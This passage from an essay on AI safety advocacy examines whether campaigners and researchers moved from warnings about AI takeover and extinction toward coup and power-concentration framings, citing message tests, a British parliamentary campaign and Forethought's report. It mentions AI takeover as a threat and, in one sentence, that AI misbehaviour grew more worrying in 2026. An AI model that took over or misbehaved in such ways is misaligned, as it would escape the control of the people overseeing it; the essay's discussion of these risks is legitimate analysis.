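His better evidence came from people who read the book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment, and people who agree to read such a book may be unusually open to its argument. In Britain, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction message to persuade over a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The same message may work on politicians, who can listen for an hour, but fail with people skimming 18 slogans.

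Soares's examples of cowardly statements include the remark that we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make biological weapons. He was criticizing only speakers who privately think superintelligence is the pressing danger. By the same standard, an advocate who fears AI takeover but talks only about dictators is also being cowardly.

Soares thought that many people in the movement were hiding what they believed, especially in Washington, which supports the critics' complaint about candour. But the belief he accused them of hiding was that AI might kill everyone. He was describing people who still found takeover likely but didn't say so, whereas the charge is that pessimists stopped finding it likely and hid the change.

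Not everyone took the message testers' advice, and people argued openly about whether to change the message without reaching agreement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in April 2026, a month after the British trial, groups in Berkeley were still teaching video-makers how to warn people about rogue AI. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer he feared that a popular movement built on everyday complaints would eventually drop existential risk altogether.

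### From campaigns to research

Proof that a campaign group picks its slogans from a poll would tell us little about why Davidson studied coups, because a researcher is choosing a subject to work on for months or years. Campaigners choose messages for people who may listen for only thirty seconds, and they can talk constantly about data centres while worrying more about superintelligence.

The known message tests came too late to have influenced him. Forethought published its report in April 2025, six months before the American test and eleven months before the British one. Campaigners had tested messages earlier, but for a different purpose. According to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites, Weiss-Blatt accused two groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, of using surveys to find the words that best convinced people AI would cause extinction. Republicans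 responded better to "dangerous AI" and Democrats to "superintelligent AI". The groups changed their wording to suit the audience but still warned of the same danger.

A deliberate switch across the whole movement would also have needed more organisation than it seems to have had. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 forum post, someone with more than ten years' experience in climate work complains that AI safety has no body that turns audience research into messages everyone can use.

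So far, the evidence of a link consists of passing remarks, such as Davidson's that warnings about coups might be more convincing. Better evidence would be a message test from before 2025 in which warnings about power concentration did better than warnings about extinction, followed by a grant for research on coups that mentioned the result. A funder's notes could also help if they showed that it preferred the subject because politicians would like it, as could drafts in which a researcher replaced AI takeover with a coup after seeing a poll. Social Change Lab planned to brief funders, so such influence is possible from 2026 onwards, and critics would be right to look for it.

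The unconscious incentive that Hutchinson suspected would not be written down in any memo. It would show only in what people did when public opinion and the evidence supported different conclusions. The second half of 2026 was a poor test, because AI misbehaviour became more worrying just as warnings about it became more persuasive to the public. A better test would come if the public grew frightened of AI dictators just as several rival companies caught up with the leader and military AI proved good at refusing illegal orders. Researchers who then said that the danger of AI dictators had shrunk would be following the evidence even though they would lose some influence by doing so.
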